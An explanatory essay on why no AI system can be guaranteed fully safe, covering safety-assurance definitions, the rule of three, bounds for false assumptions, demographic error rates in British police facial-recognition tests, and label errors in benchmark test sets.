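# Why no AI system can be guaranteed fully safe: failures from data, labels, software, hardware and third-party components

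## What a safety guarantee promises and why no AI system is fully safe

Safety assurance is the branch of engineering that studies how to know, before an accident happens, whether a system is safe enough to use. It is much older than artificial intelligence. Car and aircraft makers follow standards that set how much analysis and testing each level of risk requires. When Barrett, Fox and colleagues wrote *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), developers of the most advanced AI models had no such standard and had to decide for themselves how much analysis and testing was enough.

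A neural network learns from examples how to tell a person from a coat on a hook. Nobody writes down the rules it uses, so engineers cannot determine its behaviour by reading its design. They infer it from tests, proofs about some parts of the system, and assumptions. Because they rely on assumptions, they cannot guarantee that any AI system is fully safe.

### A camera above a press

Take a camera above a metal press in a factory. A neural network classifies each frame, and when it finds a person inside a yellow line on the floor, a relay cuts the power to the press. The manufacturer states that at most 1 in 10,000 entries across the line will leave the press running. This is a safety claim: a statement that a system will not cause a named harm, or will cause it no more often than a stated rate. (Most people who stood beside a running press would come away unhurt. To keep the arithmetic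 simple, every missed entry counts as a failure here.)

The claim becomes a guarantee once a proof or a statistical bound backs it, and a guarantee is valid only while its assumptions hold. An assumption is something a safety claim takes as true without establishing it. For instance, the manufacturer's engineers counted the misses by watching hours of test footage, and the claim assumes that they overlooked none. The claim also has operating conditions, which are the users, inputs, settings and surroundings for which the manufacturer makes it. These might be adults on foot, indoor lighting and a clean lens. The claim also covers only one configuration, the exact combination of model version, software, hardware and settings that the engineers tested. A software update gives the factory a new configuration, which the old guarantee, strictly speaking, does not cover.

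*Confidence* (Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright, 2007) describes a dependability case as reasoning from assumptions and evidence to a claim at a particular level of confidence. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) says that a claim has to be explicit to be useful, because no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions. For AI, Khlaaf's *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) proposes borrowing the operational design domain from driverless cars. This is a written description of the operating conditions in which the system should behave properly. Khlaaf argues that without one, nobody could evaluate the risk of a general-purpose model, because people put such models to too many uses.

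### Safety as engineers define it

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish Guide 51, *Safety aspects*, for the committees that write safety standards. Its second edition (1999) defines safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk", and risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. This engineering definition is weaker than the everyday sense of "safe", which often means that nothing bad can happen. The guide states that "There can be no absolute safety: some risk will remain", so a product can only be relatively safe.

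The third edition of ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014) changed this wording. It defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", which means the same as the earlier definition because a note treats "acceptable" and "tolerable" as synonyms. Its discussion of what safety is no longer flatly denies absolute safety, and mentions it only as an ideal to weigh against what is achievable. But the edition makes the same point by stating that all products and systems include hazards "and, therefore, some level of residual risk". ISO/IEC confirmed this edition in July 2025, so it is current. Anyone who quotes the earlier sentence about absolute safety should date it to 1999.

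Residual risk is the risk left after all protective measures have been taken. Electropedia's *residual risk* (2013), an entry in the IEC's online vocabulary, distinguishes the risk left after the designer's measures from the risk left after the user's. For the press, the designer's measure is the camera, and the user's measures might be a fence and a morning of training. The manufacturer can estimate the risk that remains once the camera is installed but has little control over whether anyone props open the gate in the fence.

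Under the engineers' definition, a safe system can still hurt someone one day, so "no AI system is fully safe" does not mean that no AI system is safe. A system can also be unsafe while doing exactly what its designers wanted, a point Khlaaf makes against AI developers who treat safety as making a model follow human intentions. A press that stops instantly whenever its camera detects a person meets its specification, but it creates a hazard if the sudden stop throws a hot workpiece across the room.

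Guide 51 advises writers of standards to avoid using "safe" as a description, because readers are likely to take it as an assurance of freedom from risk. It recommends naming the objective instead, as in "protective helmet" rather than "safety helmet".

### The argument

The case against a guarantee of full safety has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Every guarantee is conditional: it holds only while its assumptions hold.
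2. For an AI system, those assumptions concern data, labels, software, hardware and the parts that suppliers provide.
3. Nobody can fully check any of these.
4. Some risk therefore always remains, whatever the guarantee.

Every guarantee is conditional, almost as a matter of logic. A proof depends on its premises, and a statistical bound depends on assumptions about how the sample was drawn. Claims of impossibility are conditional too. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008), a paper about global catastrophes, observes that when experts call an event impossible, they have shown only that it is impossible if their argument is sound.

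A safety guarantee for the camera rests on several assumptions. The training footage must resemble the people who will walk past the press, and annotators must have drawn the boxes around people in that footage correctly. The driver that passes frames to the network must not drop any, and the chip must multiply correctly. If the manufacturer adapted a network that another company had trained, the original must be sound too. *AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023) examines a similar case, a network that detects pedestrians for a driverless car. It cites evidence that standard detectors find light-skinned pedestrians more reliably than dark-skinned ones. Such a flaw could come from how people collect or prepare the data, from the loss function (the formula that scores the network's mistakes in training), or from the measure developers use to judge the finished model.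 Someone who inspects only the data may therefore miss the cause.

The argument depends mostly on the empirical premise that nobody can fully check an AI system's data, labels, software, hardware and third-party components. Engineers can check a great deal, but they cannot compare the training footage with people who have not yet walked past the press. A second annotator can review the labels but may share the first one's blind spots. Software faults can go unnoticed for years. Ord and colleagues mention a simple and very widely used search routine in the standard Java libraries, where a bug was found only after nine years because it appeared only with very large lists. They also cite the arithmetic fault in Intel's Pentium chip of 1993, which affected between three and five million processors. The University of Edinburgh's *Why AI is still a fragile and vulnerable technology* describes how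 developers now commonly add their own adjustments to a third party's system and so inherit any flaws it contains, whether planted or accidental.

Every check also depends on assumptions. An engineer who tests the chip with a diagnostic program assumes that the program is correct. Ord and colleagues argue more generally in a footnote that an argument can allow for errors in its parts but cannot fully allow for the possibility that it is itself flawed, because that would take a further, higher-level argument.

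A designer can sometimes remove an assumption instead of checking it. For example, a network that reports a person in every frame never misses anyone, whatever its training data, so there is no need to assume that the data and labels are correct. But the relay can still stick, and a press that never runs is of no use to the factory. The argument that no system is fully safe is therefore about useful systems in physical surroundings.

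The argument also has a gap, because an assumption that nobody has fully checked may still be true. All the labels may be correct, for example. "Risk" in the conclusion therefore has to mean probability given what people know. In that sense the conclusion follows, because faulty labels are logically possible, and the statistician Dennis Lindley advised against assigning probability zero to anything except a logical contradiction. If "risk" instead means a physical tendency of the press to injure people, the conclusion needs more evidence than the argument supplies.

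### Certain failure, possible failure and the proof of absence

The slogan that no AI system can be guaranteed fully safe has at least three readings.

If the claim that no AI system is fully safe is read as a prediction that every system will fail, the premises do not support it. Repeated use does make failure more likely. If a factory camera has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of missing each entry across the yellow line, the chance of at least one miss is about 63% after 10,000 entries and 95% after 30,000. But this calculation assumes that the true failure rate is above zero and stays there for enough entries, and the premises establish neither. The factory might scrap the camera after a year without a miss.

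Or the slogan may mean that nobody can ever exclude failure, which is the reading the premises support. This reading is about the state of the evidence, so it applies even to a camera that will in fact never miss anyone. It leaves open whether the remaining probability of failure is one in ten or one in a billion. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) take a similar position in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, where they write of "the inevitability of uncertainty". They hold that it is "rarely" possible to assert with certainty that a claim about safety or reliability is true, which is more cautious than the slogan's "never".

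Finally, the slogan goes too far if it means that nobody can ever show the absence of failure. Engineers can show that a system made no mistakes in a given series of tests, and for some networks mathematicians can prove that no input within a stated range produces a wrong output. The first demonstration assumes that the reviewers counted correctly, and the second assumes that the chip computes what the proof describes. Both are valid if their assumptions hold. The premises rule out only a demonstration that needs no assumptions, so testing and proof still have value. The premises also do not depend on impossibility theorems, which are a separate matter.

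### What a clean test record is worth

If failure can never be excluded, the useful question is how probable it is. Suppose the engineers send people across the yellow line n times and the camera misses nobody. The observed failure rate is zero, but the true rate need not be. If the true rate is p and the tests are independent, the probability of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the less likely the clean record becomes. The usual convention is to find the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

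(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n at 95% confidence. This is called the rule of three. An upper bound here is a rate that the true failure rate is unlikely to exceed, given the tests and the confidence level. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

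Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, brought the rule to surgeons, crediting a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Surgeons at the time were reporting series of keyhole operations without a single death. Eypasch applied the rule to published series of appendix and gall-bladder operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured major vessel. The upper bounds on the risk ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100, depending on how many patients the surgeons had treated. The approximation is good even for small numbers of patients. With 20 patients, the rule gives 15%, while the exact figure is 14%.

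For the camera, 30,000 clean tests give the manufacturer's figure of 3/30,000, or 1 in 10,000. That figure holds only if the tests are independent, and 30,000 frames of one worker on one afternoon are closer to a single test than to 30,000. Khlaaf's distinction between random and systematic failure also applies. A relay wears out at random, but a network that misses a crouching man in grey overalls will tend to miss him again whenever he crouches in the same way. Repeating a test that the network has passed therefore adds almost no evidence of safety. The strength of the evidence depends on how widely the engineers sampled the people and postures that will appear at the press.

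*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety, points out that the rule also applies to subgroups. If only 300 of the 30,000 tests involved a person in a wheelchair, the upper bound for wheelchair users is 3/300, or 1%, which is a hundred times the 0.01% bound for all the tests. A count of zero failures is also reassuring only if somebody would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for reviewers of medical trials, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were when a count is zero. If the network misses a half-hidden person and the reviewer checking its output does too, the reviewer will record a success.

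### The probability that an assumption is false

The rule of three concerns failure while the assumptions hold. A formula that Ord and colleagues use brings in the other possibility. Write F for failure and A for the state of affairs in which every assumption holds. By the laws of probability,

P(F) = P(F given A) × P(A) + P(F given not-A) × P(not-A)

Two of these terms are hard to estimate. One is P(A). The other is P(F given not-A), the chance of failure once an assumption has broken. *Safe AI* (2022) has a term of the same kind, the probability that a system is unsafe given that its perception unit violates its specification. Since no probability exceeds 1, replacing both with 1 can only raise the total, and the result is a simple bound:

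P(failure) ≤ P(failure given the assumptions hold) + P(an assumption is false)

The camera passed 30,000 tests without a failure, which suggests a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000, or 0.01%. If the engineers also allow a 1% chance that some assumption is false, the bound rises to 0.01% + 1% = 1.01%, about a hundred times the manufacturer's figure. Nearly all of it comes from doubt about the assumptions, so more testing of the same kind would hardly lower it.

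| Clean tests | Chance that an assumption is false | Bound on the chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | none admitted | 0.01% |
| 30,000 | 1% | 1.01% |
| 3,000,000 | 1% | 1.0001% |
| 30,000 | 0.1% | 0.11% |

Testing a hundred times as much lowers the bound by only about a hundredth of a percentage point, while cutting the doubt about the assumptions to a tenth lowers it by almost nine tenths of a point.

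The 1% doubt about everything behind the camera is a judgement, because no test in the series measures it. If anything, it looks too low, which favours the manufacturer. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received the scrutiny of the leading ones, and they treat retractions as a lower limit on serious flaws. They also cite dosing errors in hospitals, which run at about 1–2% even though staff have every reason to get a simple sum right. Doubts also add up when a claim depends on several others. Barrett and colleagues examined a small fragment of a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. To reach 95% confidence in a conclusion with seven components, they needed 99.3% confidence in each.

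The bound is pessimistic, however, because it treats every false assumption as certain failure. A few wrong labels would probably reduce the camera's accuracy only slightly. If a false assumption led to a miss on one entry in ten, the total in the example would be about 0.11% instead of 1.01%. Ord and colleagues do the full calculation for a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. They assume a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. Even with these mild assumptions, the total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the published figure. They add that the correction matters mainly where the published figure is tiny. A small doubt about the argument changes very little for a system that fails one time in ten.

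They also argue that a second, independent argument for the same conclusion reduces the doubt, though it never removes it, so the situation is not hopeless. A pressure mat on the factory floor would add such an argument to the one based on the camera, as long as the mat and the camera do not share a power supply or some other common cause of failure.

The 1.01% figure means there is a 99% chance that misses are very rare and a 1% chance that they are frequent, perhaps extremely so. It does not mean that the camera will miss one person in a hundred, because if the labels are wrong, they are wrong for every entry and in every factory that bought the same configuration. A good first month gives a factory some evidence that misses are rare, but less evidence about conditions that did not occur that month.

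### Adding a confidence bound to a probability

The worked example takes a shortcut when it adds 0.01% to 1%, because it uses a confidence bound where the formula requires P(failure given the assumptions hold), the actual chance of a miss on the next entry. The rule of three gives a 95% confidence bound, which means that in repeated series of tests, bounds calculated this way would be at or above the true rate at least 95% of the time.

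*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows that a deliberately high estimate of an error rate can do harm by giving false reassurance. Smith's newborn daughter had tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder in an experimental screening programme, the first positive after about 13,000 correct negatives. To work out the chance that she was ill, the family needed the test's false-positive rate. The rule of three gives a deliberately high estimate of 3 in 13,000, which puts the chance of illness at 1.8%. The paper instead uses the posterior mean, which is the average of all plausible rates, weighted by how plausible each is given the data and what medical experts had said. This was 1 in 14,000, which puts the chance of illness at 5.3%, almost three times as high.

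The same correction is simple for the camera. If the engineers start by treating every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, 30,000 tests without a failure give a posterior mean of about 1 in 30,000. The bound falls from 1.01% to 1.003%, which is a negligible change compared with the 1% doubt about the assumptions. The correction and the choice of starting point would both matter more with a smaller doubt or fewer tests. Winkler and colleagues found that different conventional starting points give very different answers when there are no failures. The manufacturer can instead report the two figures separately, as an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence if the assumptions hold and a judged probability of 1% that they do not.

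## Biased data: police face matching in Britain

The maker of the factory camera had to assume that the people in its training footage resembled those who would walk past the press. British police forces make a similar assumption whenever they use software to identify a face. The test results for the police software are public and give separate error rates by sex, age and ethnicity, so anyone can check how well the assumption held.

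### How a face search works

Suppose a detective has a doorbell-camera picture of a burglar but no name. Face-matching software finds the face in this picture, called the probe, and uses a neural network to turn it into a long list of numbers. The software has already done the same for every photograph in a reference database. Developers train the network to produce similar lists for photographs of the same person and different lists for photographs of different people. The software compares the probe's list with every list in the database, gives each pair a similarity score, and returns the highest-scoring photographs for a person to look at.

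Some photograph in the database is always the best match, even if the police have never photographed the burglar. The operator can therefore set a match threshold, so that the software returns only photographs that score above it. If the threshold is too high, the software misses people who are in the database, and if it is too low, the software returns photographs of the wrong people. Testers measure misses with the true positive identification rate, which is the share of searches for people in the database that return the right person. They measure false matches with the false positive identification rate, which is the share of searches for people not in the database that still return a match.

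According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test described below, British forces run around 25,000 face searches a month on the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody photographs. A trained operator and then an investigator must check each result, and the police treat a match as intelligence rather than evidence. A false match therefore poses the greatest risk to someone unconnected to the crime whose old custody photograph comes up, because an investigator may start to treat them as a suspect.

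### The Cognitec test

The police database uses version 5.5 of Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the software for the Home Office and reported the results in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). London's Metropolitan Police assembled the probes (the photographs to be matched) in 2022. They show 401 people, mostly from agencies for actors and extras, with some teenage police cadets. They include custody-style portraits, phone and camera pictures taken indoors and outdoors, and selfies. The police supplied about 180,000 real custody photographs to search, with roughly 30,000 for each sex in each of three ethnic groups (Asian, black and white).

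The laboratory ran 3,513 searches with the person's own portrait in the database and 3,914 without it. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in all but three of the 3,513 searches. At a threshold of 0.90, it returned no strangers but found only 91.9% of the people who were in the database. At 0.80, it found 99.0% of them but returned a stranger in 2.7% of the searches for people who were not in it.

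| Group | People tested | False positive identification rate at 0.85 | At 0.80 | At 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 401 | 0.2% | 2.7% | 13.1% |
| White | 168 | 0.0% | 0.04% | 2.4% |
| Asian | 98 | 0.2% | 4.0% | 18.6% |
| Black | 111 | 0.6% | 5.5% | 23.7% |
| Black men | 51 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% |
| Black women | 60 | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% |

The overall rate of 2.7% is not representative of any of these groups. It is more than sixty times the rate for white people and about a quarter of the rate for black women. Based on the laboratory's rates for each group, black women accounted for more than half of the false matches, although they made up only 15% of the people tested. Splitting the results by ethnicity alone would have hidden most of this disparity, because the 5.5% rate for black people combines rates of 9.9% for women and 0.4% for men.

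The average also depends on who is in the test group. In the 2021 census for England and Wales, about 82% of people were white, 9% Asian and 4% black. With a test group of that make-up, the same software at the same threshold would have averaged about 0.7%. It would have looked four times as good to a buyer, even though the rate for black women would still have been 9.9%.

Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reported that at certain settings the system produced false positives for black women almost 100 times as often as for white women. That ratio is uncertain. The laboratory puts the rate for white women at 0.1% with a standard error of 0.1%, as would result if one woman out of 82 had been falsely matched. If two had been, the ratio would have been nearer 50. The difference itself is hardly in doubt, because a gap as wide as the one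 between white people and the other two groups would arise by chance less than once in a thousand tests if the true rates were equal.

### The threshold goes up and comes down

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered them to use a higher threshold, at which the bias was much smaller. According to documents that Wilding and Boffey saw, it reversed the order the following month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that produced a potential match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

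That fall is hard to interpret. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 reduced the share of true matches found by about 7 percentage points, whereas the police lost three quarters of their results. Most of the lost results may have been the wrong people, whom the higher threshold was meant to exclude. Or grainy pictures from real crimes may score low even when the match is right, which would give the forces' objection some merit. The council's figures count potential matches, whether or not they were correct, so they cannot show which explanation is right.

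The Home Office published the test in December 2025. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was "disappointing" that nobody had told it earlier. The Home Office and the police chiefs would not tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use, but the Home Office's summary gives the true match rate at the police threshold as "over 99%". The laboratory measured 99.0% at a threshold of 0.80 and 99.5% at 0.75, so the police threshold is probably 0.80 or lower.

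Even with the threshold known, the laboratory's rates would not apply unchanged to police work. The police database is about a hundred times as large as the test database, so each probe is compared with far more strangers who might look similar. It also contains a different mix of people. The test photographs were mostly sharp and well posed, and the laboratory warns that scores can change with image quality.

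The Home Office relies on human checks to catch false matches. His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary examined that assumption in 2026 and found, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, that investigators did not always corroborate a potential match before acting on it. Roughly a third of officers did not know or were unsure that a match fails the legal test for evidence of identification. The inspectors "couldn't establish with certainty" whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrest. In *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a letter to the home secretary, the Joint Committee on Human Rights mentions allegations that such software had led to the wrongful arrest of men from ethnic minorities, and asks how many cases the Home Office knows of. So there is no reliable count of the harm from the bias, and a lack of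 recorded cases is weak evidence that the harm is small.

### Is the replacement free of bias?

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from the company Idemia for a national face-matching service, which the inspectorate wants in place by December 2027. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) describes a test of the algorithm on the same 401 people. The lowest score for a true match was 3981 on Idemia's scale, and the highest for a different person was 3051. Any threshold between these scores gives no errors for any group on these photographs.

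Official descriptions of this result became less careful over time. The laboratory reported no demographic variation on its dataset at thresholds between 3052 and 3981. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test mentions settings with "no significant demographic variation in performance" and leaves the choice of settings for later. A Home Office spokesperson then told Wilding and Boffey that the algorithm "has no statistically significant bias", without mentioning settings. Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* later paraphrased a Home Office announcement as calling the algorithm "bias-free". American regulators took action against the company IntelliVision over a similar claim. The Joint Committee on Human Rights noticed the missing condition and asked whether the police would be restricted to the unbiased settings.

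How much bias could such a test have missed? The 60 black women supplied about 590 of the 3,914 searches for absent people. With no false matches in 590 independent searches, the rule of three would put the upper bound on their false positive identification rate at 0.5%. But ten photographs of one woman, like repeated frames of one factory worker, are not independent tests. The laboratory's figures allow a rough correction. At a lower threshold, 2010, the rate for black women was 9.1% with a standard error of 2.3 percentage points. Independent searches would give a standard error that large if there were only

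0.091 × 0.909 / 0.023² ≈ 156

of them. The 590 searches were therefore worth about 156, and the upper bound rises to 3/156, or 1.9%. A perfect score for every group is compatible with a stranger turning up in almost 2% of searches for black women and in hardly any for white men. Even this bound is somewhat generous to the algorithm, since the laboratory found the error-free range by looking at the scores of the same photographs. A fair trial of a threshold of 3500 would need new people.

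At 2010, the algorithm's error rate was 9.1% for black women and 3.2% for white women. The laboratory compared all six combinations of sex and ethnicity at once and obtained a p-value of 0.068, which means that differences at least this large would arise by chance in about 7% of tests if the true rates were equal. This is above the conventional 5% limit, so the laboratory did not count the variation as statistically significant.

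Here, "not significant" means that the test could not rule out chance as the cause of the differences between groups, so the true rates may still differ. The published standard errors give a 95% interval of about 1 to 11 percentage points for the gap between black and white women. This interval somewhat overstates the evidence for a real difference, because this pair has the widest gap of the fifteen possible pairs, and picking out a wide gap after seeing the results makes a chance difference more likely to look real. Even so, the data do not show that the gap is zero. With standard errors of this size, a direct comparison of the two groups would detect a true gap of 5 points only about half the time. The gap would have to be about 7 points to be detected four times in five.

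This matters more because, under one of the laboratory's criteria, a system is equitable if the variation between groups is not statistically significant. A system can meet that criterion more easily in a small test than in a large one. With six black women instead of sixty, almost any algorithm would have passed. The laboratory does point out that a test with fewer people would have had less power to reveal differences.

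None of this makes Idemia's algorithm a bad purchase. On the same photographs, it separated true matches from strangers completely, which Cognitec's could not do. Where it did make errors, the error rates for black and white women differed roughly threefold rather than a hundredfold. The evidence supports saying that the new algorithm is much better than the old one and that the test found no false matches at the recommended range of thresholds, but it falls well short of showing that the algorithm is "bias-free".

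### Evidence that did not transfer to Essex

Essex Police use live facial recognition software from Corsight to compare the faces of people passing a camera van with a watchlist of people the police want to find. In an impact assessment, the force said it would set the match threshold "at 0.6 or above" so that false positive rates would be fair across groups. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that the campaign group Big Brother Watch traced that number to the laboratory's earlier test of NeoFace, which is made by a different supplier, NEC. According to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met police use of facial recognition*, that test showed a significant imbalance between groups at 0.58 and 0.56, which made 0.6 look like a safe setting.

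The 0.6 threshold was a safe setting for NEC's NeoFace on that test's images. A similarity score has no unit, and each supplier's network produces its own scale. Cognitec's useful thresholds lie between 0.7 and 0.9, while Idemia's scores run from about 1,000 to 19,000. The laboratory states in a footnote to the Cognitec test that thresholds for different algorithms are not directly comparable. The NeoFace result therefore doesn't show that 0.6 is a safe threshold for Corsight's algorithm.

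Essex Police then commissioned tests of its own system. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), the software recognised people on the watchlist in 89% of their walks past the camera at a threshold of 55. In a University of Cambridge field trial at the same threshold, it recognised 50.7%.

The two trials took place under different conditions, so their results are not directly comparable. The laboratory replayed street footage recorded in central London and Cardiff on five bright summer days in 2022. The people in it were told to walk normally but not to look down at their phones, and the watchlist held portraits of them taken the same day. Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* reports that in Cambridge's trial, 188 actors walked past working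 police vans in Chelmsford. Differences in cameras, weather, crowds, watchlist photographs and perhaps the software version could all have contributed to the 38-point gap, but the two overall rates are not enough to work out how much each contributed. Even within the laboratory's footage, the rate ranged from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% in Piccadilly Circus. The 89% rate was measured only on those streets on those days, so Essex would have been wrong to promise it in Chelmsford.

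The trials' findings on bias also seemed to conflict. Cambridge found that the system was significantly more likely to recognise black participants than others. The laboratory found no significant difference, although its recognition rate was higher for black men (94%) than for white men (86%). The setting may explain some of that gap, because more black participants attended on the day with the best results. Matt Bland, a criminologist on the Cambridge study, told Computer Weekly that with the cameras as Essex had set them up, a passing offender was more likely to be identified if they were black. This unfairness differs from Cognitec's because it affects people the police are looking for.

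False alerts were rare in both trials, but the laboratory's reassurance about them is based on very few people. With a watchlist of 180,000, it counted seven false alerts at threshold 55, all from three people. The group rates imply that one black woman accounted for five of them. The laboratory estimates the rate for a smaller watchlist by scaling down in proportion to its size, which gives black women about 1 false alert in 1,200 walks with a watchlist of 18,000. This just meets the national police guidance, which suggests fewer than 1 in 1,000, but the estimate is based on one person's five alerts. At threshold 50, the same calculation gives 1 in 375, and the laboratory judged the system not equitable for a watchlist of that size. Science & Technology in Policing's official summary, *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm*, lists 50 among the thresholds the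 laboratory considered but gives results only for 55 and 63.

The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) confirmed that Essex had paused its cameras after receiving the Cambridge results. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) explains why the force kept the threshold at 55. The police's chief scientific adviser had warned that a higher setting would miss dangerous offenders, and that lowering it to 51 would add only 1.7% to identifications while raising false alarms by 0.23%. The same document reports that Corsight has since changed its software to reduce the disparity. If Essex now runs the changed version, the old figures describe a configuration it no longer uses.

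Essex Police resumed using the cameras in April 2026. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* repeats a company's claim that they scanned 353,000 faces without a false match. This is good evidence that false alerts are rare on average. But the count is not broken down by group, and in a mostly white crowd the number of false matches could stay at zero for a long time even if the false match rate for black women were several times the average. The count also leaves out wanted people the system failed to recognise.

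### Where the bias comes from

A common explanation for results like Cognitec's is that the developers trained the network on too few photographs of black women. That may well be right, but the laboratory's tests cannot confirm it, because they measured the software's output and did not examine its training. As with the pedestrian detector that Schnitzer and colleagues discuss, the fault could also lie in how the developers scored the network's mistakes or chose the finished model.

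The age of the software probably matters. In Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, Cognitec points out that the police run version 5.5 when 5.9 is available, and claims that later versions have much less bias. Cognitec is defending its own product, but Idemia's results give the claim some support. If the test photographs had made black women hard to tell apart, Idemia's algorithm should have performed about as badly as Cognitec's, but it performed better.

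The threshold determines how much of the bias is visible. At 0.90, Cognitec's false matches disappeared for every group, but the network still gave pairs of different black women higher similarity scores than pairs of different white men, and the errors came back when the threshold fell. Raising the threshold also exposed a second disparity, because at 0.90 the software found 98% of the Asian people in the database, 91% of the white people and 87% of the black people. The laboratory calculated that the mix of people the police search for can affect who appears in the results more than the algorithm's bias does.

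To isolate the mechanism, researchers need to train models themselves and test them on data from different sites, which is easier with medical scans than with police software. Yang, Zhang and colleagues did this in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), using chest X-rays from six collections around the world and images of skin and eyes. Their models had learned to use signs of a patient's demographic group as a shortcut to a diagnosis. Standard corrections closed most of the gap between groups on data from the same source as the training images. On images from elsewhere, the models that had looked best after correction were often no longer the fairest, and models that encoded less demographic information tended to do better. The size of the effect may differ for faces, but the study gives a reason to doubt that a setting which removes the gap on clear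 photographs of 401 people will also remove it on pictures from doorbells and dashcams.

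## Wrong labels: what mislabelled test data does to a safety figure

In the police face tests, the testers knew who each of the 401 people was before the software compared any photographs. Most AI tests rely on something less reliable, a person's judgement of what an image shows. The developer treats that recorded judgement, called the label, as the truth. A label error is a wrong answer recorded as correct in the data used to train or test a system. It can teach the network something false if it is in the training data, and if it is in the test data it can lead the developer to publish a failure rate that is too low, even if nobody miscounted.

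### Random and systematic errors in training

Suppose tired annotators mislabel one in ten of the factory camera's frames at random. Among 1,000 similar frames of a worker standing by the press, about 900 still have the label "person". Training adjusts the network to reduce its average penalty over all the frames. With the usual penalty, the average for frames like these is lowest when the network gives "person" a probability of 90%. The network's answer is still right, but it is less confident than it should be.

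If the annotators' instructions don't mention people who crouch, and the annotators label every crouching worker "clear", the network has no majority of correct labels to learn from. It learns to treat crouching workers as part of the background. In *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction between random and systematic label errors in a safety argument for a driverless train. They aim to keep random errors under control but to eliminate systematic ones, which are more likely to teach a network the wrong pattern. They also call the exact effect of wrong labels on a network an open problem, so although networks tend to tolerate random errors, there is no known limit that a developer could rely on.

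### What a wrong test label hides

In testing, however, the developer scores each frame against its own label, so 900 correct labels on similar frames do not correct the 100 wrong ones. A frame that really shows a person inside the yellow line has four possible results.

| Label | Network's output | Recorded result | At the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | Correct | The press stops |
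| Person | Clear | Miss | The press keeps running |
| Clear (wrong) | Person | False alarm | The press stops |
| Clear (wrong) | Clear | Correct | The press keeps running |

The last row is the dangerous one, because the wrong label makes the test count a miss as a success, so the test cannot reveal the failure. The third row is also misleading, since it makes a network that detected the worker look worse than one that did not.

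If the network is good and the label errors are random, most of them end up in the third row, where an engineer who looks into the false alarms will find them. Systematic errors tend to end up in the last row. If the same annotators labelled the training and test frames under the same instructions, the network has learned their mistake and its output matches the wrong label, so the camera could miss every crouching worker and still get a perfect score.

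### Label errors in ten well-known test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured how common label errors were in ten datasets used to compare models on images, text and sound. Checking every label by hand would have been too expensive, so they first used a method called confident learning to find labels that were likely to be wrong. A model predicts the label of each example without having trained on that example. The method uses those predictions to estimate how often each class is mislabelled as each of the others, then picks out the examples where the predictions most strongly favour a different label.

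Five online workers then independently checked each suspect, or each one in a random sample for the two largest datasets. They chose between the existing label, the model's suggestion, both or neither. If fewer than three chose the existing label, it counted as an error. On average, about half the suspects (51%) were errors. The error rate for a whole test set ranged from 0.15% for a set of handwritten digits to about 10% for a set of quick drawings, with an average of at least 3.3%. For ImageNet, a widely used set of photographs, it was 5.8%.

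These rates are minimums because the workers saw only the examples the method had flagged. When experts reviewed 1,934 ImageNet photographs, they found label errors in 41% of the flagged ones and 16% of the unflagged ones. Most photographs were unflagged, so Northcutt and colleagues put the true rate closer to 20%. That figure depends on what counts as an error. The 16% includes only 3.2% that clearly belonged under the other label offered, along with 9.1% that fitted both labels and 3.7% that fitted neither.

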